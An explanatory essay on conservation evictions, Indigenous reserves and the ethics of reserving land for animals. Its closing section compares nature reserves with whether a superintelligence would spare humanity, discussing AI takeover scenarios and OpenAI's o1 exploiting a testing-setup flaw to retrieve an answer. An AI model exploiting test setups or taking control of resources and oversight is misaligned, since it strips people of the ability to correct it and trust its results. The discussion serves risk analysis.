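Several villages had already sued at the East African Court of Justice over earlier evictions in 2017. In September 2022 the judges dismissed the case because the villages hadn't proved that the evictions took place outside the national park. Appeal judges found fault with that ruling in 2023 and sent the case back for a new hearing, which left it undecided six years after the evictions.

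In Ngorongoro the government relied more on persuasion and pressure. From 2022 it offered houses and land to people who moved to Msomera, a village about 600 kilometres away. It called the move voluntary and said that the population had grown from about 8,000 in 1959 to more than 100,000, which was too many for the wildlife. In 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had cut funding for schools and clinics in the area, which made staying harder.

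That August the government removed Ngorongoro's villages from the official register, which would have stopped residents from voting in local elections. The Maasai had much less power than the state, but thousands of them blocked the road that tourists use, where they could embarrass the government in front of paying visitors. A High Court judge suspended the order within weeks, and the government said the villages could vote after all.

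### The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega

Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the eastern lowland gorilla. The Batwa hunted and gathered in its highland forest until the government expelled them in the 1970s, without compensation or new land. Estimates of the number expelled range up to about 6,000. Many became landless labourers in villages around the park.

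Some Batwa went back in 2018, after years of failed talks. Minority Rights Group, a charity that supports their legal claims, reported in 2022 that park guards and soldiers had attacked their settlements in the three years after their return, killing at least 20 people and raping at least 15 women. Park officials denied any organised campaign of violence and said guards had confronted armed people who were destroying the forest for timber and charcoal.

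The second point is partly true. The forest shrank where people resettled, and some Batwa leaders took part in the trade, along with outside merchants and armed groups. None of this would justify the killings, if they happened as the charity described.

In a decision that became public in 2024, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints against African governments, found that Congo had violated the Batwa's rights to property, culture and religion, among others. It rejected the idea that protecting the forest required expelling them. It called on the government to return their land, pay compensation and apologise, but it can't force a government to comply. Congo had passed a law on the rights of its Indigenous Pygmy peoples in 2022, but after rebels captured Bukavu, the city nearest the park, in early 2025, the government could do little there.

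Other people have used the park with less trouble than the Batwa, who had no land titles. Wealthy landowners hold farms in the narrow corridor that joins the park's highland and lowland parts, and some have official titles. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee has repeatedly asked the government to cancel those titles.

### Reserves under Indigenous control

In the global comparison by Li and colleagues, reserves on Indigenous territories protected forests better than strict reserves did, which weakens the case for evictions. Two studies in the Amazon help to explain why by examining what happened when communities gained legal control.

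In Peru, Allen Blackman and colleagues (2017) compared forest in communities before and after they received title to their land. Clearing fell by more than three quarters in the year they received title and the year after, though the effect may have faded later. In Brazil, Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared forest just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories. Deforestation was lower inside territories with full legal recognition, but they found no such effect where the government had not finished the recognition process.

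The Brazilian result suggests that the legal right matters as well as the residents' way of life. A lack of secure rights might also explain why other community-run areas did poorly in the global comparison, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Indigenous control can be fragile too. The commission at Bears Ears, like the monument, rested on a presidential proclamation, and Trump ended the commission with a signature. In Australia, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander groups look after about half the area of the national reserve system through Indigenous Protected Areas, which they set up through voluntary agreements with the federal government. These agreements aren't laws, so they don't by themselves prevent mining.

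### Who gets the exceptions

Critics of conservation often say that governments enforce the rules against weak people and make exceptions for powerful ones. Loliondo and Kahuzi-Biega fit this description closely, as do the Amazon countries in the 2019 count, where 83 percent of the legal changes were for industry and 9 percent were for local people.

The American record is less clear because the result depends on how the changes are counted. If each legal change counts separately, tribes that gather plants received 186 exceptions and industry received 34. Counting the plant regulation as one decision reduces the total to 84 changes and raises industry's share from 13 to 40 percent. By area, more than half of the land removed is due to two presidential decisions that Utah's leaders supported and most of the tribes involved opposed. The tribes' exceptions only let them gather plants where the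 impact was insignificant, while Yosemite's miners received the land itself.

New York's exceptions went to a mining company and to skiers, but also to ordinary householders at Raquette Lake. The New York court cases restrained the state, which is itself a powerful party. Powerful interests seem to do less well where outsiders can sue and the public must vote, though one state is not enough evidence to establish that.

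The records also exaggerate the pattern. A mining company that wants to use a park can hire lawyers and ask for a change in the law, so its success appears in the register. A herder who wants grass usually enters without asking, and appears in an arrest log or a human rights report. Companies would therefore dominate the list of exceptions, and herders the list of arrests, even if officials turned away the same share of each.

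Investigators also choose cases because something went badly wrong. They rarely report on a park where guards treated everyone decently, or where an official quietly refused to allow a dam. Loliondo and Kahuzi-Biega are good evidence that governments can commit serious abuses in the name of conservation, but they don't show how common such abuses are. To find out, researchers would have to pick parks at random, list everyone who broke the rules or asked to change them, and compare what happened to the rich and the poor.

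## Ethical arguments about animals and land

Governments removed people from land at Loliondo and Kahuzi-Biega in the name of wildlife. Whether wild animals have any claim to land, and whether having more of it does them good, are questions for moral philosophy. Philosophers who believe in such a claim disagree about its basis. None of the four theories discussed here leads to a target of 30 percent, and only one specifically supports setting aside half, under strict conditions.

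### Sovereignty for wild animals

The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think that wild animals belong to communities of their own, which should have something like the sovereignty of nations, and that people should deal with them much as they deal with foreign countries. In *Zoopolis* (2011) and a reply to critics, *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, and pigeons and city rats as residents without citizenship.

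Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals need the same protection that sovereignty gives people. When people's way of life depends on a territory, sovereignty protects them from conquest, settlement and expulsion. Wild animals also depend on particular places, often more than people do. A swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan gains little from a right to roam the whole Earth. People also threaten wild animals' habitats much as colonists threatened the lands of indigenous peoples.

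The philosopher Oscar Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, objected that predators and their prey are no more a community than two armies at war. Donaldson and Kymlicka answered that sovereignty can belong to a whole habitat even if its animals don't form a community, because lions and gazelles both have an interest in keeping bulldozers off the savanna. They added that many human states also contain groups that have little to do with one another.

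Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument implies reserving all the land that wild animals now hold. They want no further expansion of settlements, roads or mines into it, and no human population growth beyond what already developed land can support. About half of the Earth's land still shows little human influence, so stopping expansion today would reserve roughly that share. This matches Wilson's figure only by coincidence, since stopping in 1700 would have reserved much more, and each year of delay leaves less to reserve. Countries that cleared their forests long ago would also give up less than Brazil or Congo, unless they had to return some land under the duty to remedy past injustices, which Donaldson and Kymlicka also recognise.

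### Property rights in habitat

John Hadley, in *Animal Property Rights*, proposes extending property rights, which liberal democracies already recognise, to animals. He expects arguments from labour or first occupancy to fail, so he starts from need. He argues that animals can't meet their basic needs without their habitat, and that this interest is strong enough to justify a property right in it. *Ecological Justice and the Extinction Crisis* (Wienhues 2020) describes this as a right to use things like trees and water and to exclude people who would do damage.

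Animals can't negotiate, so Hadley would give them human guardians, as courts do for people with severe cognitive impairments. If a company planned to build on a wetland, the guardian could bargain with the company on behalf of the animals there. The guardian could negotiate but not necessarily veto the project, so the theory doesn't set a fixed share of land for animals. They would keep the land they need, except for any their guardians concede.

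Someone could favour animal property rights without believing that animals are owed anything. Hadley, in a separate chapter also called *Animal property rights*, distinguishes two versions of the theory, only one of which treats habitat as a matter of basic justice. A government might adopt the other simply because property law seemed a good way to slow habitat loss.

### Shares among species

Wienhues extends justice to every living thing, including plants. In her view nobody originally owned the Earth, so anyone who takes part of it needs a justification that considers the needs of other creatures. She is wary of the idea that humanity owns a fixed share of the planet, because exceeding that share might seem to justify drastic measures against individual people. She instead favors rights to use what one needs.

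What justice requires depends on how scarce land and other resources are. If every creature could at least meet its minimal needs, Wienhues thinks justice could require people to cause no extinctions, and Half-Earth would fall short because it allows some. If resources are too scarce for that, people must still keep extinctions as low as they can. Half-Earth could then be a just compromise if everyone could still meet their basic needs, reserving at least half of the physical space was the most effective way to limit extinctions, and the wealthy bore most of the cost.

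Wienhues doesn't claim that all these conditions hold, and the condition about reserving half looks especially hard to meet. Because reserving more land always saves more species, a duty to minimise extinctions would require increasing the share until it threatened people's basic needs. That limit might be well below or well above 50 percent, depending largely on what counts as a basic need. If everyone needs a Western standard of living, she writes, the world is already too crowded for any just division.

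The Australian philosopher Freya Mathews (2016), in *From Biodiversity-based Conservation to an Ethic of Bio-proportionality*, thinks conservationists have been asking for the wrong thing. The Convention on Biological Diversity calls for "viable populations" of species, which she reads as a minimum. A review she cites put the average estimate of a viable population at 4,169 individuals, while humans number in the billions. The low standard makes wild places hard to defend while their animals are still common. The Kimberley, in north-western Australia, is larger than Germany and has about 35,000 people. Campaigners against mining there had to talk mostly about a few endangered species, although they wanted to save wildlife in great numbers.

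Mathews starts from the premise that all living things are entitled to their own existence, whether or not their species is rare. She adds that wild animals helped to shape the places they live in and belong only to themselves. From this she derives a principle she calls bio-proportionality, which holds that each species should be as abundant as it can be while every other species is abundant in proportion. There would still be fewer wolves than deer under this principle, because wolves eat deer.

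Mathews doesn't specify what fraction of land to protect, but she wants large, connected protected areas and a "dramatic" though voluntary fall in human numbers. To estimate the right proportions, ecologists would look at a time before people had greatly disturbed a region. The result would depend largely on the date they chose. A planner who used Europe in 1500 as the standard would reserve much less land than one who used Europe before farming. Mathews doesn't regard the standard as rigid, and would accept a larger human population if people learned to live in ways that helped other species.

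### The objection from suffering

All four theories treat keeping or expanding habitat as a benefit to the creatures in it. Some economists and philosophers doubt this because most animals have far more young than can survive. In a stable population, an average of one offspring per parent survives to replace it, and the rest die first. Many starve or are eaten alive. Horta concludes in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010) that suffering in nature vastly outweighs happiness. He thinks people tend to miss this because they picture healthy adult mammals when they think of wildlife.

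Suppose a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs over a lifetime and two of the young survive to breed. If each survivor's life has a value of +100 and each early death a value of −1, the total is 200 minus 1,998, or about −1,800. If each early death is instead valued at −0.05, perhaps because a tadpole feels very little, the total is about +100. The numbers are invented, but they show that whether the total is positive or negative can depend on how much an animal feels in a life of a few days. A reserve with twice as many ponds would double the total in either case.

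Writers who accept the pessimistic view draw different conclusions about land. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite some who argue that people should reduce wild habitat rather than save it, including Brian Tomasik, who published his essay under the name Alan Dawrst. Horta argues for helping the animals. Managers could give a starving population both food and contraceptives, for example, so that the extra food didn't lead to more starvation later.

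### How strong the objection is

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in what had seemed a more general proof of the pessimists' view, published by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in 1995. Ng had assumed that pleasure and pain both use some of an animal's bodily resources, and that natural selection therefore limits them. From this he concluded that suffering exceeds enjoyment overall. In the corrected model, either could predominate. A higher rate of failure to reproduce could even raise average welfare, because evolution might make a common failure only mildly unpleasant.

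Zach Groff warned in *How much do wild animals suffer?* that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. It also doesn't affect Horta's argument from numbers, which needs only the facts about reproduction and a judgement that early deaths are bad enough to outweigh the survivors' pleasures. That judgement is the argument's weak point, because nobody can measure what a newly hatched fish feels, if it feels anything. People also disagree about how to weigh suffering against pleasure. Ng criticises those who count only suffering. A person who did so would object to any reserve with animals in it.

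Uncertainty about whether most wild animals live miserable lives is a fairly good reason to keep habitat. People can clear a forest later if they learn that most lives in it are miserable, but they can't bring back its extinct species if they learn the opposite. The drawback of waiting is whatever suffering the animals endure in the meantime.

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply instead that even if some animals would have been better off never existing, it doesn't follow that those already alive would be better off dead, and a bulldozer harms them. This is a sound objection to clearing a forest, but it covers only the animals alive when the clearing begins. Most of the animals that a reserve affects haven't been born yet. The reply therefore gives no reason to restore a drained wetland, where the question is whether to bring new animals into existence.

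Donaldson and Kymlicka rely more heavily on autonomy. To stop falcons from killing songbirds, people would have to confine both, and captive wild animals often try to escape. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare this to intervening in another country. Honduras has far more murders than Japan, but hardly anyone thinks Japan should take over Honduras to make its people safer. Hondurans have an interest in running their own lives, and wild animals have a simpler form of that interest.

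Horta answers that an animal has to survive for a while before it can live in its own way, and notes that the two theorists see nothing wrong with domesticated animals depending on people. Kymlicka conceded part of this in an interview, GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*. He said the argument for sovereignty is weak in principle for species that have huge numbers of young and don't care for them. Most animals belong to such species, so this is a large concession. He still had a practical objection. If people somehow made frogs have fewer tadpoles, they might then have to feed the fish and birds that eat tadpoles, and each intervention would lead to another.

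Autonomy is a good reason to leave elephants alone but a poor one for tadpoles. The better reason to leave tadpoles alone is that nobody yet knows how to help them without making things worse.

People can already help wild animals in some ways inside reserves. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that people should vaccinate wild animals against a new disease that could devastate an ecosystem, because this would let the animals go on living independently. He rejected permanent feeding and management.

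In a small reserve, it is harder to decide whether to care for the animals or leave them alone. Palmer, Gamborg and Sandøe discuss Denmark's new nature parks, where managers keep horses on 5 to 30 square kilometres of fenced land and have to decide whether to feed them in a hard winter. The horses come from domestic stock, which may create a duty of care. The fence also matters, because it can stop hungry animals from looking for food elsewhere.

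If managers can learn to reduce suffering in places like these, the pessimists' own premises give less support to shrinking habitat. But helping a pond full of tadpoles is much harder than feeding a herd of horses, and a thousand small parks would be easier to manage this way than one reserve the size of the Amazon.

### When a reserve helps a species and harms animals

In 2001 New Zealand's conservation department dropped poisoned bait from helicopters over Campbell Island, a remote nature reserve. The poison stops blood from clotting, and a rat that eats it usually takes several days to die. The operation killed every rat on the island, perhaps 200,000 of them. Managers could then bring back the Campbell teal, a flightless duck that had survived only on a nearby islet.

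For someone who counts species, as Wilson did, this was an almost complete success, because the world kept a duck it might have lost and the rats belonged to one of the most common species on Earth. But 200,000 animals died painfully for the sake of a few hundred ducks, which matters to someone who counts individuals. Nobody has the figures for a full count of individuals, which would also include the chicks the rats would have eaten over the following centuries had they lived, and the early deaths of most of the young born to the rats or to whatever animals replaced them.

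Managers can also do harm by adding a predator. In *The ethics of the ecology of fear against the nonspeciesist paradigm* (2010), Horta examines proposals to return wolves to places such as Scotland. Wolves kill some deer and frighten others away from places where young trees grow, so the forest may recover. An ecologist would consider the reserve healthier, but the deer would live in fear and some would die in pain. Horta points out that people would reject such a plan if the frightened animals were human.

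Mathews has reasons to take either side in cases like these. She wants people to avoid harming living things, and she complains that a preference for rare species leads people to treat common ones, such as kangaroos, with contempt. But her historical standard would favour the teal, since Campbell Island had no rats before ships brought them. She says her ethic needs a procedure for settling conflicts between native and introduced species. Bio-proportionality provides target population sizes, but it does not specify how much pain managers may cause in reaching them.

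### The guardian problem

A guardian appointed to speak for the animals of Campbell Island would have had to decide whether to approve the poison. A conservation biologist in that role would probably have approved it for the sake of the teal. A guardian who shared Horta's concern for individual animals might have demanded a less painful method, or refused. Both could sincerely claim to represent the animals. Because animals cannot correct their guardian, whoever represents them also decides what is good for them.

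Human guardianship has a milder form of the same problem. A person with dementia may have left instructions, and relatives can tell a judge if the guardian ignores those instructions. The guardian also has only one client. The Revelator describes a proposal by the lawyer Karen Bradshaw to create trusts for wild animals, like those some people set up for their pets. A trustee can see whether a dog is well fed and happy, but the trustee of a valley looks after both herons and the frogs they eat, and can't do the best for both.

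*Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) notes that a proxy speaks for someone, not merely something. A guardian therefore has to know who the clients are before asking what they want. A rare orchid has no claim of its own if only animals that can feel count. But if every living thing counts, as Wienhues believes, the guardian represents both the orchid and the deer that eats it, even though their interests conflict.

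Animals' behavior is some evidence of what they want. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that many wild animals avoid people and resist captivity even after years of it, which they take as a preference for being left alone. Horta points out that a trapped animal also fights its rescuer, though it would presumably accept the help if it understood. A guardian could therefore cite the same resistance as a reason to leave animals alone or to stay and help them.

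People would still draw the borders if animals had sovereignty and governed themselves, so sovereignty doesn't avoid the problem. Donaldson and Kymlicka say openly that they decide what sovereignty should achieve and then construct communities that will achieve it, rather than looking for communities that already exist in nature. Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, prefers a model based on states that live under another state's protection. He argues that talk of sovereignty hides how much human governments must do to stop their own citizens from harming animals. Humans would hold the power under either model, but his makes this more explicit.

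Money can distort a guardian's judgement too. Under Hadley's scheme, a guardian might let a mine go ahead in exchange for a smaller area elsewhere. If the government that appointed the guardian also collected royalties from the mine, outsiders would have reason to doubt the bargain, and the animals couldn't appeal. Letting other people challenge the guardian in court would help, as citizen suits have in New York's forest preserve.

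A court can enforce New York's timber ban more easily than it could review Hadley's proposed guardians, because it can tell whether someone has felled trees without deciding what is good for a deer. But the ban doesn't require anyone to help a starving deer.

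## What writers on AI infer from nature reserves

Some writers on artificial intelligence compare humanity's future with that of wild animals today. People have overwhelming power over other species and still leave them some land. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, might likewise leave people and the animals around them a small share of whatever it controlled.

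The relative sizes make the prospect of an AI sparing the Earth look quite hopeful. Governments report about 18 percent of the world's land as protected or conserved, whereas the Earth is only about 0.2 percent of the combined mass of the Sun's planets. An AI that could mine the other planets would give up a much smaller fraction by sparing the Earth than people have given up by protecting land. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development go further and say a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so large.

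### Why a cheap share may still go unpaid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answered the enthusiasts with some arithmetic. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap so that daylight still reaches the Earth. The gap would cost it this fraction of the Sun's output:

share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d²

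Here r is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The answer is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger, but he won't do it just because he is rich. He could also spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that whether he would spend it depends almost entirely on that condition.

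Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't count on buying the sunlight instead. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this doesn't guarantee the weaker party a living. Many horses were no longer worth the cost of their hay after cars arrived, even though they could still pull carts. A superintelligence could probably get more out of the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

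He also says an AI might want the last sliver of sunlight because companies train AI to solve hard problems, and systems that give up easily are less profitable. In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found that the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It used a flaw in the testing setup to start the machine and retrieve the answer. This is good evidence that the model persists at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

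Yudkowsky's narrow point, that a low price doesn't produce a buyer, fits the history of conservation well. Buying the tropical rare-species sites that Dinerstein and colleagues listed would cost governments roughly 0.03 percent of world output a year for five years, but they have mostly put new reserves elsewhere.

### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, accepts that a superintelligence would need some reason to spare people. In a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, he argued that a tiny amount of concern could be enough. People care slightly about whether weak creatures get what they want, and he thought that together they would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI would care a million times less than that.

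Spending on parks supports his figure for people. Waldron and colleagues estimate that the world spent nearly 300 millionths of its output on protected areas in 2020. Even if 99 percent of that was for the sake of tourism and clean water, the rest would exceed one millionth of world output.

How much sunlight an AI would have to give up to preserve life on Earth depends on which life it is trying to keep. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A trillionth is only about 0.2 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, too little for forests and oceans. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is more than 400 times that. An AI that cared only enough to give up a trillionth could therefore keep every living person in artificial habitats, while nearly all wild animals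 died from the loss of sunlight.

Soares doubted that much about AI can be inferred from human kindness, because that kindness came from many accidents of human evolution and history. Christiano thought that having many causes pointed the other way, since other minds would probably have some causes of kindness of their own. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Neither man could test his view on more than one example. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

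Soares's second objection bears more directly on reserves. An AI might care about people in some sense and still not give them what they would choose. He and Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People protect pandas more eagerly than giant earwigs, and if they had the technology they might alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh, so that it caused less pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise remove loneliness, or music, from human life. People would still exist, and the AI could say it had preserved them, but they would have no control over how much was set aside for them or even over their own minds.

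Christiano answered that someone who wants to help another creature normally stops if the creature hates the help. This reply is fairly strong for people, who could tell an AI what they object to, but much weaker for animals. The rats of Campbell Island had no way to refuse a plan that favoured a rare duck, and an AI with strong views about nature might redesign a whole forest without any objection from the animals living there.

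### Standing for animals in AI values and rules

Even if a superintelligence did look after people, animals might still depend on how much people cared about them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which would give a superintelligence the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret objects that this goal includes animals only indirectly. He compares it to an AI that worked out the wishes of men alone and considered women only as far as men cared about them. Men might prove generous after enough reflection, but few people would want to rely on that.

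Moret would have the AI directly take into account the interests of every sentient being, including any digital minds that can feel. He cites factory farming as evidence that human concern is a poor safeguard. He also worries that people who love nature might spread wildlife, and a great deal of suffering, to other planets. He acknowledges that other considerations might make his proposal wrong to attempt in practice.

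His proposal gives animals weight in decisions rather than reserving them a share. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. Human interests would make up almost none of the total if every ant counted as much as a person, and almost all of it if each ant counted a billionth as much. Whoever chose the weights would largely decide the result. Reserving a share avoids part of this problem because it fixes the animals' total first, though someone would still have to divide that total among them.

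Other animal advocates want to teach AI a few general values. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* suggests that compassion and fairness toward every being that can suffer might be enough. Its author is 98 percent confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, but would leave harder questions, such as how far to intervene in nature, to a more capable AI. An AI with these values might protect a wetland, or might drain it after concluding, as some philosophers have, that most lives there are miserable.

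Current training methods may also be too crude to convey a precise share. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles, but Anima International doubts that this method can give those principles exact relative weights. A team led by its author found that most AI models call animal welfare important when asked, but differ much more in whether they defend animals when a user pushes back.

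Official rules occasionally mention animals. Serbia's 2023 guidelines say that AI must be in harmony with the wellbeing of humans, animals and the environment. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider. That year, animal advocates also proposed that the EU's AI Act cover harm to sentient nonhumans and that the United Nations' AI advisory body include a representative for animals.

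No AI law, governance framework or published model specification from 2025 or 2026 appears to reserve a share of land, energy, computing power or anything else for animals. The existing texts contain at most a request to consider animals, similar to the requests in early conservation treaties that governments act "as far as possible".

### One eighth of the Solar System

Elvis and Milligan (2019) make the clearest proposal for a reserved share beyond the Earth in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, though it doesn't concern animals or AI. They propose that people use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material for as long as their economy keeps growing exponentially, and leave the rest as wilderness. The main beneficiaries would be future people, who, like animals, can't bargain with the present generation.

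Elvis and Milligan chose one eighth because people would need time to stop the growth in their use of new material. If that use grows by 3.5 percent a year, it doubles about every 20 years. Three doublings take it from one eighth to everything, so an economy that reached one eighth would have about 60 years left. They chose 3.5 percent because iron production has grown at about that rate since the early Industrial Revolution.

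The limit would restrict mining very little for a long time. One eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is more than a million times the known reserves on Earth, and they estimate that a space economy would take about 400 years to use that much. They want people to agree on the limit now, before any business depends on exceeding it. Mining more distant material would only slightly delay running out. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but it would last only about another 60 years if the economy kept growing at the same rate.

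The one-eighth figure follows from a stated problem, unlike Half-Earth's 50 percent, but it depends heavily on the growth rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and the world economy still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. If material use grew that fast, the warning time would shrink to about four years.

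| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time from one eighth to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5 percent | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 22 years |
| 70 percent | 1.3 years | 4 years |

To keep 60 years of warning at 10 percent growth, people would have to stop expanding their resource use at about 1/300 of the total. Elvis and Milligan reject limits stricter than one eighth, such as one sixteenth, because small errors in the growth rate make predictions that far ahead unreliable. That concern is sensible if growth is steady, but it is a poor reason to keep the one-eighth limit if AI makes growth much faster.

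These writers also have to decide how to measure what is set aside. They would measure planets by surface area and most asteroids by mass, and let heavier use in one place offset lighter use in another. They admit that miners would lobby for whichever measure suited them. For example, if a valuable gas lay near the surface of a moon, a company would want to count the mass it removed instead of the area it dug up.

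In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan criticises a different argument for protecting other worlds, that they are pristine places people can only spoil. He thinks people are part of a Solar System still under construction and should treat conservation as one way of building it. Elvis and Milligan mostly avoid this criticism, because their argument is about running out of material and they allow some human impact on wilderness.

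### Reserves as a test of the comparison

The 18 percent of land under protection overstates how much people have given up for other species, because many parks are on land that few people wanted and others supply people with water or fish. A superintelligence might need nothing from wild places, so an estimate of its generosity based on human parks should start well below 18 percent.

How much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone probably depends on when it has to choose. Rain, mud and strong gravity make the planet an awkward place for machines, so an AI with a mature space industry might value it about as little as governments value tundra. But the first factories, mines and power stations would all be on Earth. During those years, the planet would be more like lowland forest beside a growing city, which governments have been slow to protect.

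The scenario in *AI 2040* shows how much it matters which land an economy takes. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. By 2036, industrial zones and dense new settlements occupy about 1 percent of the world, and the rest consists of "Historic & Nature Preserves". These preserves cover far more land than 30x30 or Half-Earth would set aside, but badly placed mines could still destroy most of Dinerstein and colleagues' rare-species sites without exceeding that 1 percent, because the sites cover only slightly more than 1 percent of the land.

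The 99 percent also includes Paris and New York. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* points out that the scenario doesn't specify whether people would stay in these preserves, who would choose the land, or who would pay to maintain it. It predicts that under a market, the richest communities would preserve their own surroundings first. A preserve in this sense seems to be any place that changes slowly, a much weaker condition than a protected area has to meet.

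An AI could stretch such definitions further than any government has. It might store the DNA of every species, run a simulation of the Amazon, and report the forest as conserved. An AI that ran the official database could also change a definition, and every entry that relied on it, in one afternoon. Governments took eight years to agree on what an OECM was, which gave conservationists time to argue about it.

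Setting aside an honestly measured share of land for a species can still leave it worse off. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and enjoy killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and dedicate a proportional amount to ant colonies. Then they release the anteaters beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants, who can't understand what an anteater farm is, have their land but would have been better off without their protectors.

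Fixed rules might prevent this but could create other problems. In another of Conitzer's stories, people treat the "Ant Hill" as sacred and never alter it, so the ants are safe but can't settle other planets, even if they would have liked to. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer thinks that question may have no good answer, which makes it a harder version of the guardian problem that already exists for herons and frogs.

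AI would probably be much better than rangers at detecting violations. With microphones and cameras throughout a forest, it could detect a single gunshot. However, much of the harm in enforcement records came from governments that knew what was happening. A superintelligence that controlled the land, the sensors and the courts would not face citizen suits like New York's, and better monitoring would mainly help it enforce whatever rules it preferred.

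The gap in Yudkowsky's ring of solar collectors would need guarding too. Collectors break and drift, and some would eventually shade the Earth unless something kept moving them out of the way. A superintelligence that decided to spare the sunlight would have to keep devoting resources to clearing the gap for as long as anything on Earth needed light.
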